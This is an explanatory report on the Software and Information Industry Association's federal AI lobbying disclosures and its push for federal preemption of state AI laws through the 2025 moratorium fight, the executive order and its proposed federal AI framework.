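# The Software and Information Industry Association's federal AI lobbying and its position on preempting state AI laws

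## SIIA and what its lobbying reports disclose

The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) is a trade association based in Washington, DC. Its members include AI developers, software and platform companies, data and analytics firms, academic and scientific publishers, education technology companies and suppliers of financial market data. SIIA lobbies federal and state governments on their behalf, and it wants Congress to pass a law that would override state AI laws.

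SIIA had about 400 members in 2025. Its *2025 Policy Priorities* (2025), the agenda it published as a new Congress and administration took office, gives the number as "nearly 400" in the introduction and "over 400" on a later page. The policy team had nine people, including the president, Chris Mohr, who joined in 2015. Paul Lekas ran public policy and government affairs. He had earlier worked on AI policy for the US government, according to the staff biographies on SIIA's website in early 2025. Two of the other jobs bear directly on state AI laws. Bethany Abbate managed AI policy, and Abigail Wilson managed state policy after leading privacy and AI work at BSA, another software trade association.

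### Developers and content owners in one association

SIIA describes itself as the only association that represents both the companies that develop and deploy AI and the companies that create the information AI systems run on. That breadth is a selling point, but its members' interests can conflict. AI developers need large amounts of text and data to train their models, and they benefit if the law lets them train without a licence. Scientific publishers sell access to their text, so they benefit if the law requires one. A financial data company that builds AI tools from its own databases may have both interests.

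State law can divide them too. For a developer with customers in fifty states, one national rule is cheaper to follow than many, while a content owner may find that only a state legislature is paying attention to its concerns. In June 2025, Songwriters of North America (2025) asked senators to reject a federal moratorium on state AI laws because, for many songwriters, state legislation had been the only accessible way to fight unauthorised use of their work and identities. The letter is not SIIA's, and journal publishers differ from songwriters, but any owner of content that AI developers want could make the same argument.

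In its 2025 agenda, SIIA took a firmer position on state AI laws than on copyright. On copyright, it asked for support for existing law, which it called well equipped for new technologies. Members in both camps could accept that, since each could hope that the courts would read existing law its way. On state AI laws, SIIA asked for federal legislation "to preempt a patchwork of state-level AI regulations". It also wanted strong preemption in federal laws on consumer privacy and children's online safety. The agenda does not show how the members reached these positions or whether any of them objected.

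### Federal preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a whole subject. Suppose Ohio required every customer-service chatbot to disclose at the start of a conversation that it is software, and Oregon also required a reminder every hour. A company with customers in both states would have to satisfy both rules, which is what the industry means by a "patchwork". Congress could write one disclosure rule and forbid the states to add to it, which would void Oregon's hourly reminder. Congress could instead set a minimum and let Oregon go further, in which case the company would still face two rules. Or it could stop the states from enforcing their laws and put little or nothing in their place, as the moratorium that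 Congress considered in 2025 would have done. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, examined enacted state laws that the moratorium might have voided in five areas, including children's online safety, government use of AI and harms from generative AI. The rules a company would face under preemption therefore depend on how much state law Congress removes and what it enacts instead.

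### How a lobbying report works

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to register with Congress and report every quarter on a form called the LD-2. The Act requires an LD-2 to include certain information, though not much, while SIIA can choose what to put in a letter or press statement.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Preparation and research for a contact count towards the 20 percent. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. An organisation with lobbyists on its own staff must register once its lobbying expenses pass $16,000 in a quarter. The party that does the lobbying is the registrant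 and the party it lobbies for is the client; an organisation with its own lobbyists is both. SIIA appears in the public database both as a registrant for its own lobbying and as the client of outside firms.

Once registered, a filer must submit an LD-2 report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The filer first picks one or more general issue codes from a fixed list, such as CPI (computer industry), CPT (copyright, patents and trademarks) and TRD (trade). AI has no code of its own, so a filer who lobbied on it has to choose a broader code and then write "artificial intelligence" in the free-text line beneath it.

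Anyone counting AI lobbyists therefore has to search that text. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) did so for the consumer group Public Citizen in *Generative Influence*, using search terms that included "data centers" and "autonomous vehicles". They found 3,570 people who reported lobbying on AI issues at least once in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, 91, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association closer to SIIA's line of business, had 45. As Tanglis and O'Grady point out, the method misses a lobbyist who wrote "energy infrastructure" and meant data centers. It also gives full weight to a lobbyist for whom AI was one phrase in a long list. Public Citizen wants AI regulated and blames lobbyists for the lack of regulation, but the count does not depend on that argument.

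Most of what a reader can learn from an LD-2 is in its free-text line, "specific lobbying issues". The Act requires filers to list bill numbers there as far as practicable, but it does not require them to say whether they supported or opposed a bill. For example, ProPublica's *Lobbying by Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA)* summarises the filings of Crossroads Strategies, one of SIIA's outside firms. The only bill it lists is S. 1409, the Kids Online Safety Act, and it does not show which side SIIA was on. SIIA's 2025 agenda calls the bill a "flawed" proposal.

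The filer also lists the institutions contacted, which may include the House, the Senate and federal agencies, but not the office, the official or the date. Not every conversation with the government counts as a lobbying contact. In the executive branch, the Act covers the President and Vice President, the staff of the Executive Office of the President, senior appointees, generals and admirals, and certain political staff. It does not generally cover career civil servants, so a talk with a career scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose voluntary AI risk framework SIIA promotes, would not normally count. Testimony before a congressional committee and comments on a Federal Register notice are also exempt. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media 'Unlobbyists' Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) lists other kinds of influence that mostly go unreported, including public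 relations, polling, paid grassroots campaigns and strategic advice from former lawmakers.

A lobbying firm reports its income from the client, while an organisation with its own lobbyists reports its expenses. Both round to the nearest $10,000 and give a single total for the quarter, with no breakdown by issue. According to the Public Affairs Council (2026), a professional body for government-relations staff, an in-house total includes employees' pay for the time they spend lobbying, overhead, outside consultants' fees, coalition dues and a share of trade association dues.

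An organisation that reports expenses must also tick one of three accounting methods, and the choice can change what the number means:

- Method A uses the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. It covers federal lobbying only and leaves out grassroots campaigns.
- Method B uses the tax definition for charities that report their lobbying under section 6033(b)(8) of the Internal Revenue Code. It includes state lobbying.
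- Method C uses section 162(e) of the same code, which stops businesses from deducting lobbying costs. It too includes state lobbying.

A trade association would normally choose between Method A and Method C. The choice matters for SIIA because it employs a state policy manager and lobbies state legislatures. Under Method C, SIIA would report what it spends fighting a state AI bill in the same total as what it spends asking Congress to preempt that bill.

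Payments to outside firms also make the totals harder to read. Under the House guidance, an organisation should include these payments in its own expenses, while each firm reports the same payments as income. If an association spends $200,000 in a quarter, including $50,000 on a firm, the association reports $200,000 and the firm reports $50,000. Adding the two gives $250,000, which counts the firm's $50,000 twice. Subtracting the firm's fee is not reliable either. Legilist's *Information Tech platform offering professional development and education opportunities*, an entry in a lobbying database about another client, warns that organisations do not always include the fees and that a reader cannot tell from a filing whether they did, so it is safer to keep the figures separate.

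The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checks a random sample of lobbying reports every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) examined 101 reports and estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports and all their relevant issue codes for 87 percent. For reports that listed contact with federal agencies, filers could document all of it 81 percent of the time. Those figures are decent, but GAO tested only whether filers could support what they had reported, not whether they had reported everything.

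GAO also explains why an association's reports reveal so little about its members. When an association hires lobbyists, the association is the client, not its member companies. A filer has to name a member only if that member contributes more than $5,000 to the lobbying in a quarter and actively takes part in planning or directing it, so paying dues is not enough. An AI developer and a publisher can both help pay for SIIA's lobbying without being named in the reports.

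### TwinLogic's report for the third quarter of 2022

A filing that the U.S. Senate (2022) published in its lobbying database shows what SIIA's lobbying reports disclose and what they leave out. It predates the fight over preempting state AI laws by more than two years, so it is not a guide to SIIA's current lobbying.

The report covers July 1 to September 30, 2022, and lists TwinLogic Strategies, LLP, a government relations firm, as the registrant and SIIA as the client. Elizabeth Frazee of TwinLogic filed it on October 18, two days before the deadline. TwinLogic reported $50,000 in income and left the lines for expenses and accounting method blank, as a lobbying firm should.

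Five issue codes follow. Under trade, TwinLogic listed information technology supply chains and legislation on competition with China. Under telecommunications, it listed spectrum, broadband and the 2021 infrastructure law. Under labor and antitrust, it listed only "competition policy". The copyright and patent entry covers patent quality, software patents, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law on online copyright. The last entry, for the computer industry, lists privacy legislation, children's and student privacy, "Artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias", and online content moderation together.

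Those five words are all the report contains on AI. TwinLogic listed no bill numbers on any subject and did not mention state law or preemption. "Algorithmic bias" suggests a concern with automated decisions that discriminate, a common worry about AI at the time, but SIIA might have wanted to pass a law on the subject, block one, or change a definition in one.

TwinLogic listed four lobbyists under the computer industry code. Three had worked in the House: Frazee for two Republican congressmen and the Energy and Commerce Committee, Greg Barnes as counsel to the Judiciary Committee, and Nicholas Ornstein for Representative Mike Thompson. The fourth, Veronica O'Connell, listed no earlier government post covered by the Act. For every code, TwinLogic reported contacting the House and Senate but no federal agency. It named no affiliated organisation, and therefore no SIIA member.

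The filing does not show how much of the $50,000 went on AI. congress.wiki, a website that summarises lobbying data, divides each filing's amount evenly among its issues. That method would assign $10,000 to the computer industry code, under which AI is one of several topics. An even split is convenient for ranking issues, but it does not measure how much time lobbyists spent on each one.

The repeated wording in these reports is weak evidence of what TwinLogic did in any given quarter. In its February *Lobbying Registration* for SIIA, at the start of the engagement, TwinLogic Strategies (2022) listed "Artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias" among the issues it expected to work on. The same phrase appears in the third-quarter report and in the fourth-quarter report, which the U.S. Senate (2023) published the following January and which also lists $50,000 of income. The entry stayed the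 same even though OpenAI released ChatGPT during the fourth quarter. TwinLogic may have done the same AI work in both quarters, or it may have copied the text forward.

### Later filings, and the reports for 2025 and 2026

ProPublica's *Lobbying by SIIA* lists nine quarterly reports from TwinLogic, running from the first quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2024. TwinLogic also hired a subcontractor, Winn Strategies, whose client is listed as "TwinLogic Strategies on behalf of SIIA". According to ProPublica's *Lobbying by TwinLogic Strategies on Behalf of SIIA*, Winn's lobbyist was Chani Wiggins, a former assistant secretary of homeland security for legislative affairs, and the firm registered for the same issues as TwinLogic, including AI and algorithmic bias. Subcontracting adds to the double counting, because if SIIA pays TwinLogic and TwinLogic pays Winn out of that fee, the same dollars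 can appear in SIIA's expenses and in both firms' income.

Crossroads Strategies registered later, effective October 2023, and listed children's online safety and privacy as its subject. Crossroads has lobbied on data centers for another client, the Data Center Coalition, so a search for the firm's name and AI topics can return work unrelated to SIIA.

| Filer | Period | Amount | AI | Education and children | Copyright | Bill numbers |
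|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinLogic, registration | February 2022 | None required | "Artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias" | Children's privacy, student data privacy | "IP legislation" | None |
| TwinLogic, LD-2 | Third quarter 2022 | $50,000 | Same phrase | Same items | Copyright, the 1998 Act, technical measures | None |
| TwinLogic, LD-2 | Fourth quarter 2022 | $50,000 | Same phrase | Same items | Same items | None |
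| Crossroads, in ProPublica's summary | From October 2023 | Not stated | None in the registration | Children's online safety and privacy | None in the registration | S. 1409 |
| Winn, in congress.wiki's summary | Latest filing January 2026 | Not stated | "Artificial intelligence", no detail | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Preemption appears in none of the three TwinLogic documents. The 2025 moratorium could not have.

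Only the last row reaches the period when Congress and the White House were arguing over state AI laws. congress.wiki lists the computer industry and artificial intelligence as the subjects of SIIA's recent filings, names Winn Strategies as the lobbying firm, and dates the latest filing to January 2026. A quarterly report filed in January covers October to December, and President Trump signed his executive order against certain state AI laws in December 2025. The timing suggests that SIIA may have lobbied on preemption but doesn't establish it, because "artificial intelligence" could mean preemption, research funding, copyright, or all three.

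Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. TwinLogic's two reports from 2022 total $100,000 for half a year, across five issue codes. They are too old and too broad to determine SIIA's share of that market.

SIIA's own quarterly reports would be more informative than any outside firm's, because they cover its staff's work and should include what it paid to firms. They are in the Senate's public database under the registrant name "SIIA", number 48873, with Chris Mohr as the contact. The filings described above, TwinLogic's from 2022 and the summaries of Crossroads' and Winn's work, are not enough to establish what amounts or bills SIIA's in-house reports for 2025 and 2026 list, or whether they mention the moratorium or preemption by name. A reader of those reports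 would do best to check the "specific lobbying issues" line first, then the accounting method, then the dollar figure.

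## SIIA's response to the moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025, four months after SIIA published its policy agenda, House Republicans advanced a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. They put it in the budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

### The moratorium from the House to the Senate vote

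The House text covered state and local laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, such as software that scores loan applicants. States could still have passed such laws. But Senator Maria Cantwell (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce.

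The law firm Hogan Lovells' *US House of Representatives passes proposal to prohibit enforcement* describes several exceptions in the text. States could enforce requirements that federal law imposed or that applied in the same way to comparable systems without AI. They could charge reasonable, cost-based fees if they treated AI and other systems alike. They could also enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* lists this last exemption among the changes House Republicans made before the floor vote. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214.

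Under the moratorium, Colorado could still have used an ordinary civil rights law against a lender that discriminated with the help of AI, but it could not have enforced its AI Act, which requires developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Cantwell expected prosecutors to keep their powers over sexual deepfakes but victims to lose the right to sue under state AI laws. She also listed 17 states whose privacy laws let people opt out of automated profiling, and expected the moratorium to block those provisions where they applied to AI.

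A direct ban posed a procedural problem in the Senate because its Byrd Rule requires everything in a reconciliation bill to bear directly on the budget. The Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, therefore tied the moratorium to federal funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) explains that the committee's June 5 text would have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that chose to regulate AI. The subsidies came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays to extend internet service.

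Later in June the Senate Commerce Committee described the provision as an "optional $500 million state AI program". In *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the committee announced that the Senate parliamentarian had again found that the provision complied with the Byrd Rule. It also argued that participating states could keep their technology-neutral laws on privacy and children's safety. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that AI companies disagreed about whether preemption was worth risking broadband funds, and that the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley opposed the moratorium.

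On June 30, Blackburn and Cruz offered a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) describes its added exceptions for laws protecting children, artists and workers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) objected that the exceptions covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A law against cloning a singer's voice deliberately burdens voice-cloning software, so the exception might not have covered it.

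The Senate removed the provision the next day. The vote was 99 to 1, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). A majority that large almost certainly included senators who had supported some version of the moratorium, so the vote is a poor measure of how many opposed every form of preemption.

### SIIA's statement of June 9

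Four days after the Senate committee released its text, SIIA backed "national, uniform rules" for AI, cited nearly 1,000 state bills and called the Senate proposal a "first step". It also asked for broadband funds to reach the states quickly.

The statement did not mention the moratorium's ten-year term, one of the most disputed parts of the proposal. It called the moratorium a first step, presumably toward a federal AI law that would replace the state laws, but did not describe what that law should contain or give a deadline for it. The moratorium itself might have made Congress less likely to act, because companies that wanted relief from state laws would have had less reason to press for a federal replacement once states could not enforce them.

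SIIA's membership may explain its request about broadband. Its education technology companies need schools and homes to have good internet connections, and SIIA had supported federal funding for school connectivity in a Supreme Court case. A long dispute over which states qualified for BEAD money could have hurt those members even if the moratorium helped AI developers. SIIA did not give this explanation, but it fits the wording of the request.

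Other trade associations were more direct. The Consumer Technology Association urged senators to "preserve the 10-year moratorium", and the National Retail Federation supported a pause on both existing and future state laws. On the same day as SIIA's statement, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and a long list of mostly local chambers told Senate leaders that they "strongly support" the ten-year term. SIIA did not sign that letter, but its absence means little because the national technology associations did not sign it either. The Commerce Committee also did not include SIIA among the supporters it quoted, but it presented those quotations as a sample.

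SIIA's statement was therefore a qualified endorsement. It supported the Senate proposal as a move towards national rules, but SIIA did not specify whether it wanted a moratorium of ten years, five years or only until Congress passed a law. SIIA's *Monthly Policy Newsletter* (2025) for June described the statement as support for uniform national rules, without endorsing the moratorium by name.

The June newsletter lists letters to Congress on research funding, children's privacy, government procurement and litigation finance, but none on the moratorium, either from SIIA alone or with a coalition. SIIA's *Monthly Policy Newsletter* (2025) for July also lists no such letter and does not comment on the Senate vote. SIIA would probably have included a major letter, since the newsletters exist to show members what it has done for them. However, they do not cover May, when the House was considering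 the bill, and they might not mention private lobbying. SIIA does lobby privately, and in June it told members that it had been "active behind the scenes" against New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models.

### The Justice Department filing and the defence bill

After the Senate vote, the Trump administration looked for ways to limit state laws without a new statute. SIIA noted in its July newsletter that the White House's AI Action Plan directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding discretionary grants. SIIA listed 15 features of the plan that it had long advocated, but the grant condition was not among them.

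In August, the Justice Department asked the public to identify state laws that unduly burden interstate commerce, raise costs or harm markets, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Files Comments on DOJ's RFI on Burdensome State Laws* (2025). The request mattered because courts can strike down some state laws for burdening interstate commerce even if Congress has passed nothing on the subject.

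In its September reply, SIIA argued that differing state laws on privacy, AI and content moderation imposed significant compliance costs, and it asked for federal preemption, according to its *Monthly Policy Newsletter* (2025) for August and September. EPIC (2025), which opposed the Justice Department's request, reported that SIIA wanted the department to use "all available tools" against state regulation. EPIC named SIIA's targets as Maryland's data privacy act and children's online laws in California and New York, none of which is primarily an AI law. SIIA objected to state AI rules as part of a wider complaint about state regulation of technology, which it had also made in its January agenda.

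SIIA's September filing was more aggressive than its June statement, which commented on a proposal before Congress. The filing asked the executive branch to act against laws already enacted.

Congress returned to preemption in November. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, led an effort to put it in the annual defence bill. Defence bills pass every year, which makes them attractive for measures that might fail alone. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that Scalise conceded on December 2 that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

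The tech industry lobbied hard for this attempt, but SIIA's role is unclear. SIIA's *Monthly Policy Newsletter* (2025) for November mentions no letter or statement on AI preemption in the defence bill. A few months earlier, SIIA had joined a coalition letter asking Congress to use the same bill to raise purchasing thresholds for government contracts. It also kept arguing for preemption elsewhere. Paul Lekas, its head of public policy, stressed the subject when he testified at a House hearing on children's online safety.

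### The December executive order

President Trump signed his executive order on December 11. A draft had leaked on November 20, and the White House had apparently put it on hold, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also sought to make some federal grants depend on a state's compliance, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). In *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025) expected state laws on children and on states' own use of AI to survive.

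SIIA said in a statement the next day that durable preemption had to come from Congress. The law supports that view. A president can direct federal agencies, but ordering them to sue a state does not void the state's law, and a later president can withdraw the order. *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies that the order did not itself change their compliance obligations.

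SIIA could hold this view and still want the Justice Department to use "all available tools", because lawsuits might remove particular state laws while Congress worked on a general one. But the two positions are open to different criticisms. A state legislator could accept a national AI law and still object to a federal campaign against state laws before Congress had agreed on a replacement.

The order had some effect even without lawsuits. In March 2026, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* reported that fear of angering the White House was holding back Republican lawmakers' AI safety bills in several states. But by June, according to Levy's *States push forward with targeted AI regulations despite Trump's warning*, states were passing more AI laws and the White House had not carried out its threats to sue them or withhold money. SIIA's doubts about how much an executive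 order could achieve seem justified so far.

### Testing the patchwork argument

SIIA's main figure for the patchwork, the nearly 1,000 state bills in its June statement, was roughly right. In *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025), MultiState reported tracking 1,064 AI bills across all 50 states.

But companies only have to comply with bills that become law, and most do not. PYMNTS's *States Have Introduced 260 AI-Related Bills So Far This Year* (2025) reported that the Brookings Institution counted 260 AI measures introduced in the first half of 2025, of which 22 (about 8 percent) had become law, though some of the others were still pending. The gap between 260 and 1,064 suggests that the two counts used very different definitions of an AI bill.

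Laws in force are a better measure. Legislatures in 40 states enacted AI laws in 2025, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited by LexisNexis (2025). Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported an estimate by Public Citizen, which opposed the moratorium, that it would have blocked at least 200 laws. Both sides had a reason to count generously, since opponents wanted to show how much protection people would lose and supporters how much companies had to obey.

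Even these counts do not measure the burden on any one company. Hawaii's 2025 law against using facial recognition with automated traffic enforcement, for instance, is an AI law, but it requires nothing of a company that sells accounting software. A count can also understate the burden, because a single broad law in a large state may cost a company more than twenty narrow ones. The Chamber's coalition also argued that companies that want one national product will build it to satisfy the states that regulate, which affects customers in other states too. That is a fair argument, but it also means that a company may need only one product built to the strictest rules, which is cheaper than fifty versions.

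The best evidence of harm would be the added cost of complying with each new state law, given what a company already does to comply with the others. SIIA's newsletters from June to November 2025 give no such figure. They summarise the Justice Department filing and a September blog post on the patchwork, both of which assert harm without estimating its cost. In October, according to SIIA's *Monthly Policy Newsletter* (2025), SIIA published a report with Oxford Economics on the economic effects of digital markets regulation, but the newsletters mention no equivalent for state AI laws.

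Other business groups offered only slightly more evidence of what state laws cost. The Chamber cited its own 2024 report, in which 25 percent of small business owners were not using AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns and a majority worried about the cost of obeying laws in other states. These figures measure worry, which can affect decisions, but not the cost of any law. ACT | The App Association (2025), which also wants a single national framework, acknowledged that the full cost of differing state laws was still unclear.

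### Objections, and SIIA's replies

In June 2025, six state attorneys general told Senate leaders that the industry had overstated the patchwork problem. They argued that states regularly work together and build on one another's laws, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025). Their argument is supported by the similar rights to opt out of profiling in 17 states. SIIA has partly accepted that states can coordinate. Earlier in 2025, SIIA's Bethany Abbate told a group of state policymakers that they could avoid a patchwork by following existing frameworks such as the federal government's voluntary AI risk framework, according to SIIA's *Striking the Balance*. If states can coordinate that well, the case for overriding them is weaker. SIIA's best answer would be evidence that they have not coordinated, such as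 examples of two laws that one product cannot easily satisfy.

A more serious objection to the moratorium was that it removed protections without replacing them. Consumer Reports made this point after the Senate vote, in a statement quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Top Data Privacy, AI Developments of 2025* (2025). Consumer and civil rights groups went further, telling senators in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) that no version of the moratorium was acceptable. But many critics would have accepted a federal law. A bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general opposed the House text but welcomed a federal partnership on AI, according to *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025). An earlier bipartisan letter had recommended a federal framework that attorneys general could help enforce. These critics could agree with SIIA on national rules,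 but not on whether states should lose their powers before those rules exist.

SIIA did not answer this objection in its June statement, but it did later, in its Federal AI Legislative Roadmap and in an October blog post by Lekas. California had just enacted SB 53, a transparency law for the most advanced AI models, after SIIA urged the governor to veto it. Lekas argued that the law should push Congress to write a national framework for those models. Supporters of state regulation could reasonably say this helps their case, since a state law that California could not have enforced under the moratorium had given Congress a reason to act.

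State legislators also objected on constitutional grounds. In a comment to the Justice Department, 46 legislators and civil society organisations called state policymaking "the backbone of federalism" (EPIC, 2025). In November, more than 290 state lawmakers from both parties asked Congress to keep preemption out of the defence bill (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*). SIIA replies that software crosses state lines, so one state's rules impose costs on companies and customers elsewhere. This is a good reason for Congress to regulate AI, but it does not settle whether states should be free to go further.

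SIIA does not oppose every state AI law. In October 2025 it applauded California's governor for signing SB 243, which requires transparency and safeguards for companion chatbots, and said the law would not stifle innovation. The Journal's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported that by June 2026, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon had also passed chatbot laws that year. Chatbots may be a better test of the patchwork argument than a count of bills, because the same product can fall under all of these laws. Even if each law is reasonable by itself, a company could struggle to comply with all of them if they define a companion chatbot differently or require different warnings.

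## The federal AI law SIIA proposes

In December 2025, the month of Trump's executive order, SIIA published its Federal AI Legislative Roadmap, which describes the law it wants Congress to pass. The Roadmap covers oversight of foundation models (general-purpose models on which many applications can be built), regulation of AI deployment, harmonisation of rules at home and abroad, and infrastructure for innovation. SIIA's June statement on the moratorium had named nothing to replace the state laws, but in the Roadmap SIIA asked for federal rules as well as preemption.

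SIIA had proposed federal AI regulation once before, in its *Blueprint for Government Oversight and Regulation of AI* (2023). The blueprint specifies who would regulate what, though SIIA has since moved away from part of it.

### The 2023 blueprint

Under the blueprint, Congress would pass a fairly thin statute that defined "high-risk AI systems" and left the details to the agencies that already oversee sectors such as housing, health, employment and education. As a starting point, SIIA offered a member's definition, which covered systems intended for uses that "pose a material risk of significantly harming people or property" or of cutting off access to essential services. Each agency would decide which systems in its sector were high-risk and what companies had to do about them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would guide the agencies, and a White House office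 would coordinate them. SIIA strongly opposed creating a new regulator.

SIIA thought self-assessment and transparency were enough for most AI. Under its proposal, a hospital that uses AI to sort invoices would mostly be left to check the system itself. If the hospital also used software to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, health regulators would probably call that use high-risk and set requirements for it.

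The blueprint is weakest on enforcement. SIIA argued that existing civil rights and consumer laws already apply to AI and saw "no need for additional enforcement authorities". That works if a biased system breaks a discrimination law, but it is less clear what would happen to a company that skipped a required risk assessment and had not yet harmed anyone.

SIIA also treated general-purpose AI as a separate problem. It said that regulating these systems at the development stage would be "a fool's errand", particularly as open-source versions spread, and it preferred restrictions on specific harmful uses. Two and a half years later, its Roadmap listed oversight of foundation models as one of its four areas. Oversight can mean much less than regulation, so this may not be a full reversal, but it is a large change of emphasis. State legislation probably contributed to the change. By late 2025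 California had a law on the developers of advanced models and New York was about to have one, and SIIA would have struggled to ask Congress to override those laws while opposing any oversight of the models.

### What the four areas would mean in practice

SIIA had already accepted in principle that foundation models should be subject to testing, documentation, risk assessment and some transparency duties. The blueprint recommended these for all AI systems "where appropriate", as long as companies could protect their trade secrets. SIIA has consistently wanted NIST to do the technical work, but NIST is not a regulator, so another body would have to penalise violations. The state laws most exposed to preemption here are those aimed at model developers, above all California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

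Deployment covers far more organizations, including any bank, school or employer that uses AI to make decisions about people. The blueprint would give them different duties depending on their sector and put existing agencies in charge. It says federal law "must preempt state law on AI oversight", which would threaten laws like Colorado's AI Act. An ordinary state law against discrimination would be more likely to survive, since SIIA relies on such technology-neutral laws to argue that new enforcement powers are unnecessary.

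SIIA's state lobbying in 2025 suggests it would accept deployment rules that limit the heavier duties to high-risk uses and don't hold a model's supplier responsible for everything a customer does with it. SIIA says it joined a coalition against California's AB 1018, a bill on discrimination by automated decision systems, and that the coalition wanted the bill confined to high-risk uses. In Colorado, SIIA opposed an amendment that it said would make AI providers liable for employment and consumer decisions in which they had no part.

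SIIA praised SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, but asked the governor to veto AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of them, because its definition of a companion chatbot could have covered educational tools. A federal law that preempted all state rules on deployment would displace SB 243 along with the state measures SIIA opposed.

Within the United States, harmonisation mostly means preempting state laws. Abroad, the blueprint supported the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and international technical standards for managing AI. Neither would directly bind a company unless a government wrote it into law. SIIA also does not want the United States to harmonise with whatever other governments do. In 2025 it told the European Commission that there was no need to extend the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, to AI,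 because the Act already applied when a covered platform built AI into its services.

SIIA's proposals on infrastructure for innovation mainly concern what the government should do. In 2023, SIIA asked for money for NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department's science programs, and for shared computing resources for researchers. By September 2025, it was also urging policymakers to deal with AI's demand for electricity. Congress could do all of this without overriding any state AI laws, although SIIA presents the four areas as one package.

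In September 2025, SIIA sent a letter for a congressional hearing on the White House's AI Action Plan, asking Congress to build on the plan with a "risk-based, pro-innovation policy framework". It made its case again in January 2026, in a letter to the House Science Committee for another hearing on the plan. At that hearing, the American Institute of Physics reported, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, previewed a "Great American AI Act", which would give the government's AI testing center a basis in statute.

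### California and New York as a test

SIIA often says that AI rules should be federal. If that is its real objection to state laws, it should accept the same duties when Congress imposes them. The frontier model laws of California and New York make it possible to check, at least partly, whether SIIA objects to the duties themselves.

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which would have required, among other things, that developers of the largest models be able to shut them down. SIIA objected in a statement, saying that the bill would burden innovators and that "oversight should be coordinated at the federal level". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose work led to SB 53.

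SB 53 is mostly a transparency law. Large developers of frontier models, the most capable foundation models, must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new model. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the law codified voluntary commitments by companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

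SIIA opposed the bill anyway. It worked with a California Chamber of Commerce group on the bill throughout the 2025 session, issued a statement against it in September and then sent Newsom a letter asking him to veto it. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). In October, SIIA called the enacted law a "vast improvement" on SB 1047, though it kept some of its objections. The praise may be partly diplomatic, since SIIA had failed to stop the law, but it suggests that SIIA doesn't consider publishing a safety framework unreasonable in itself.

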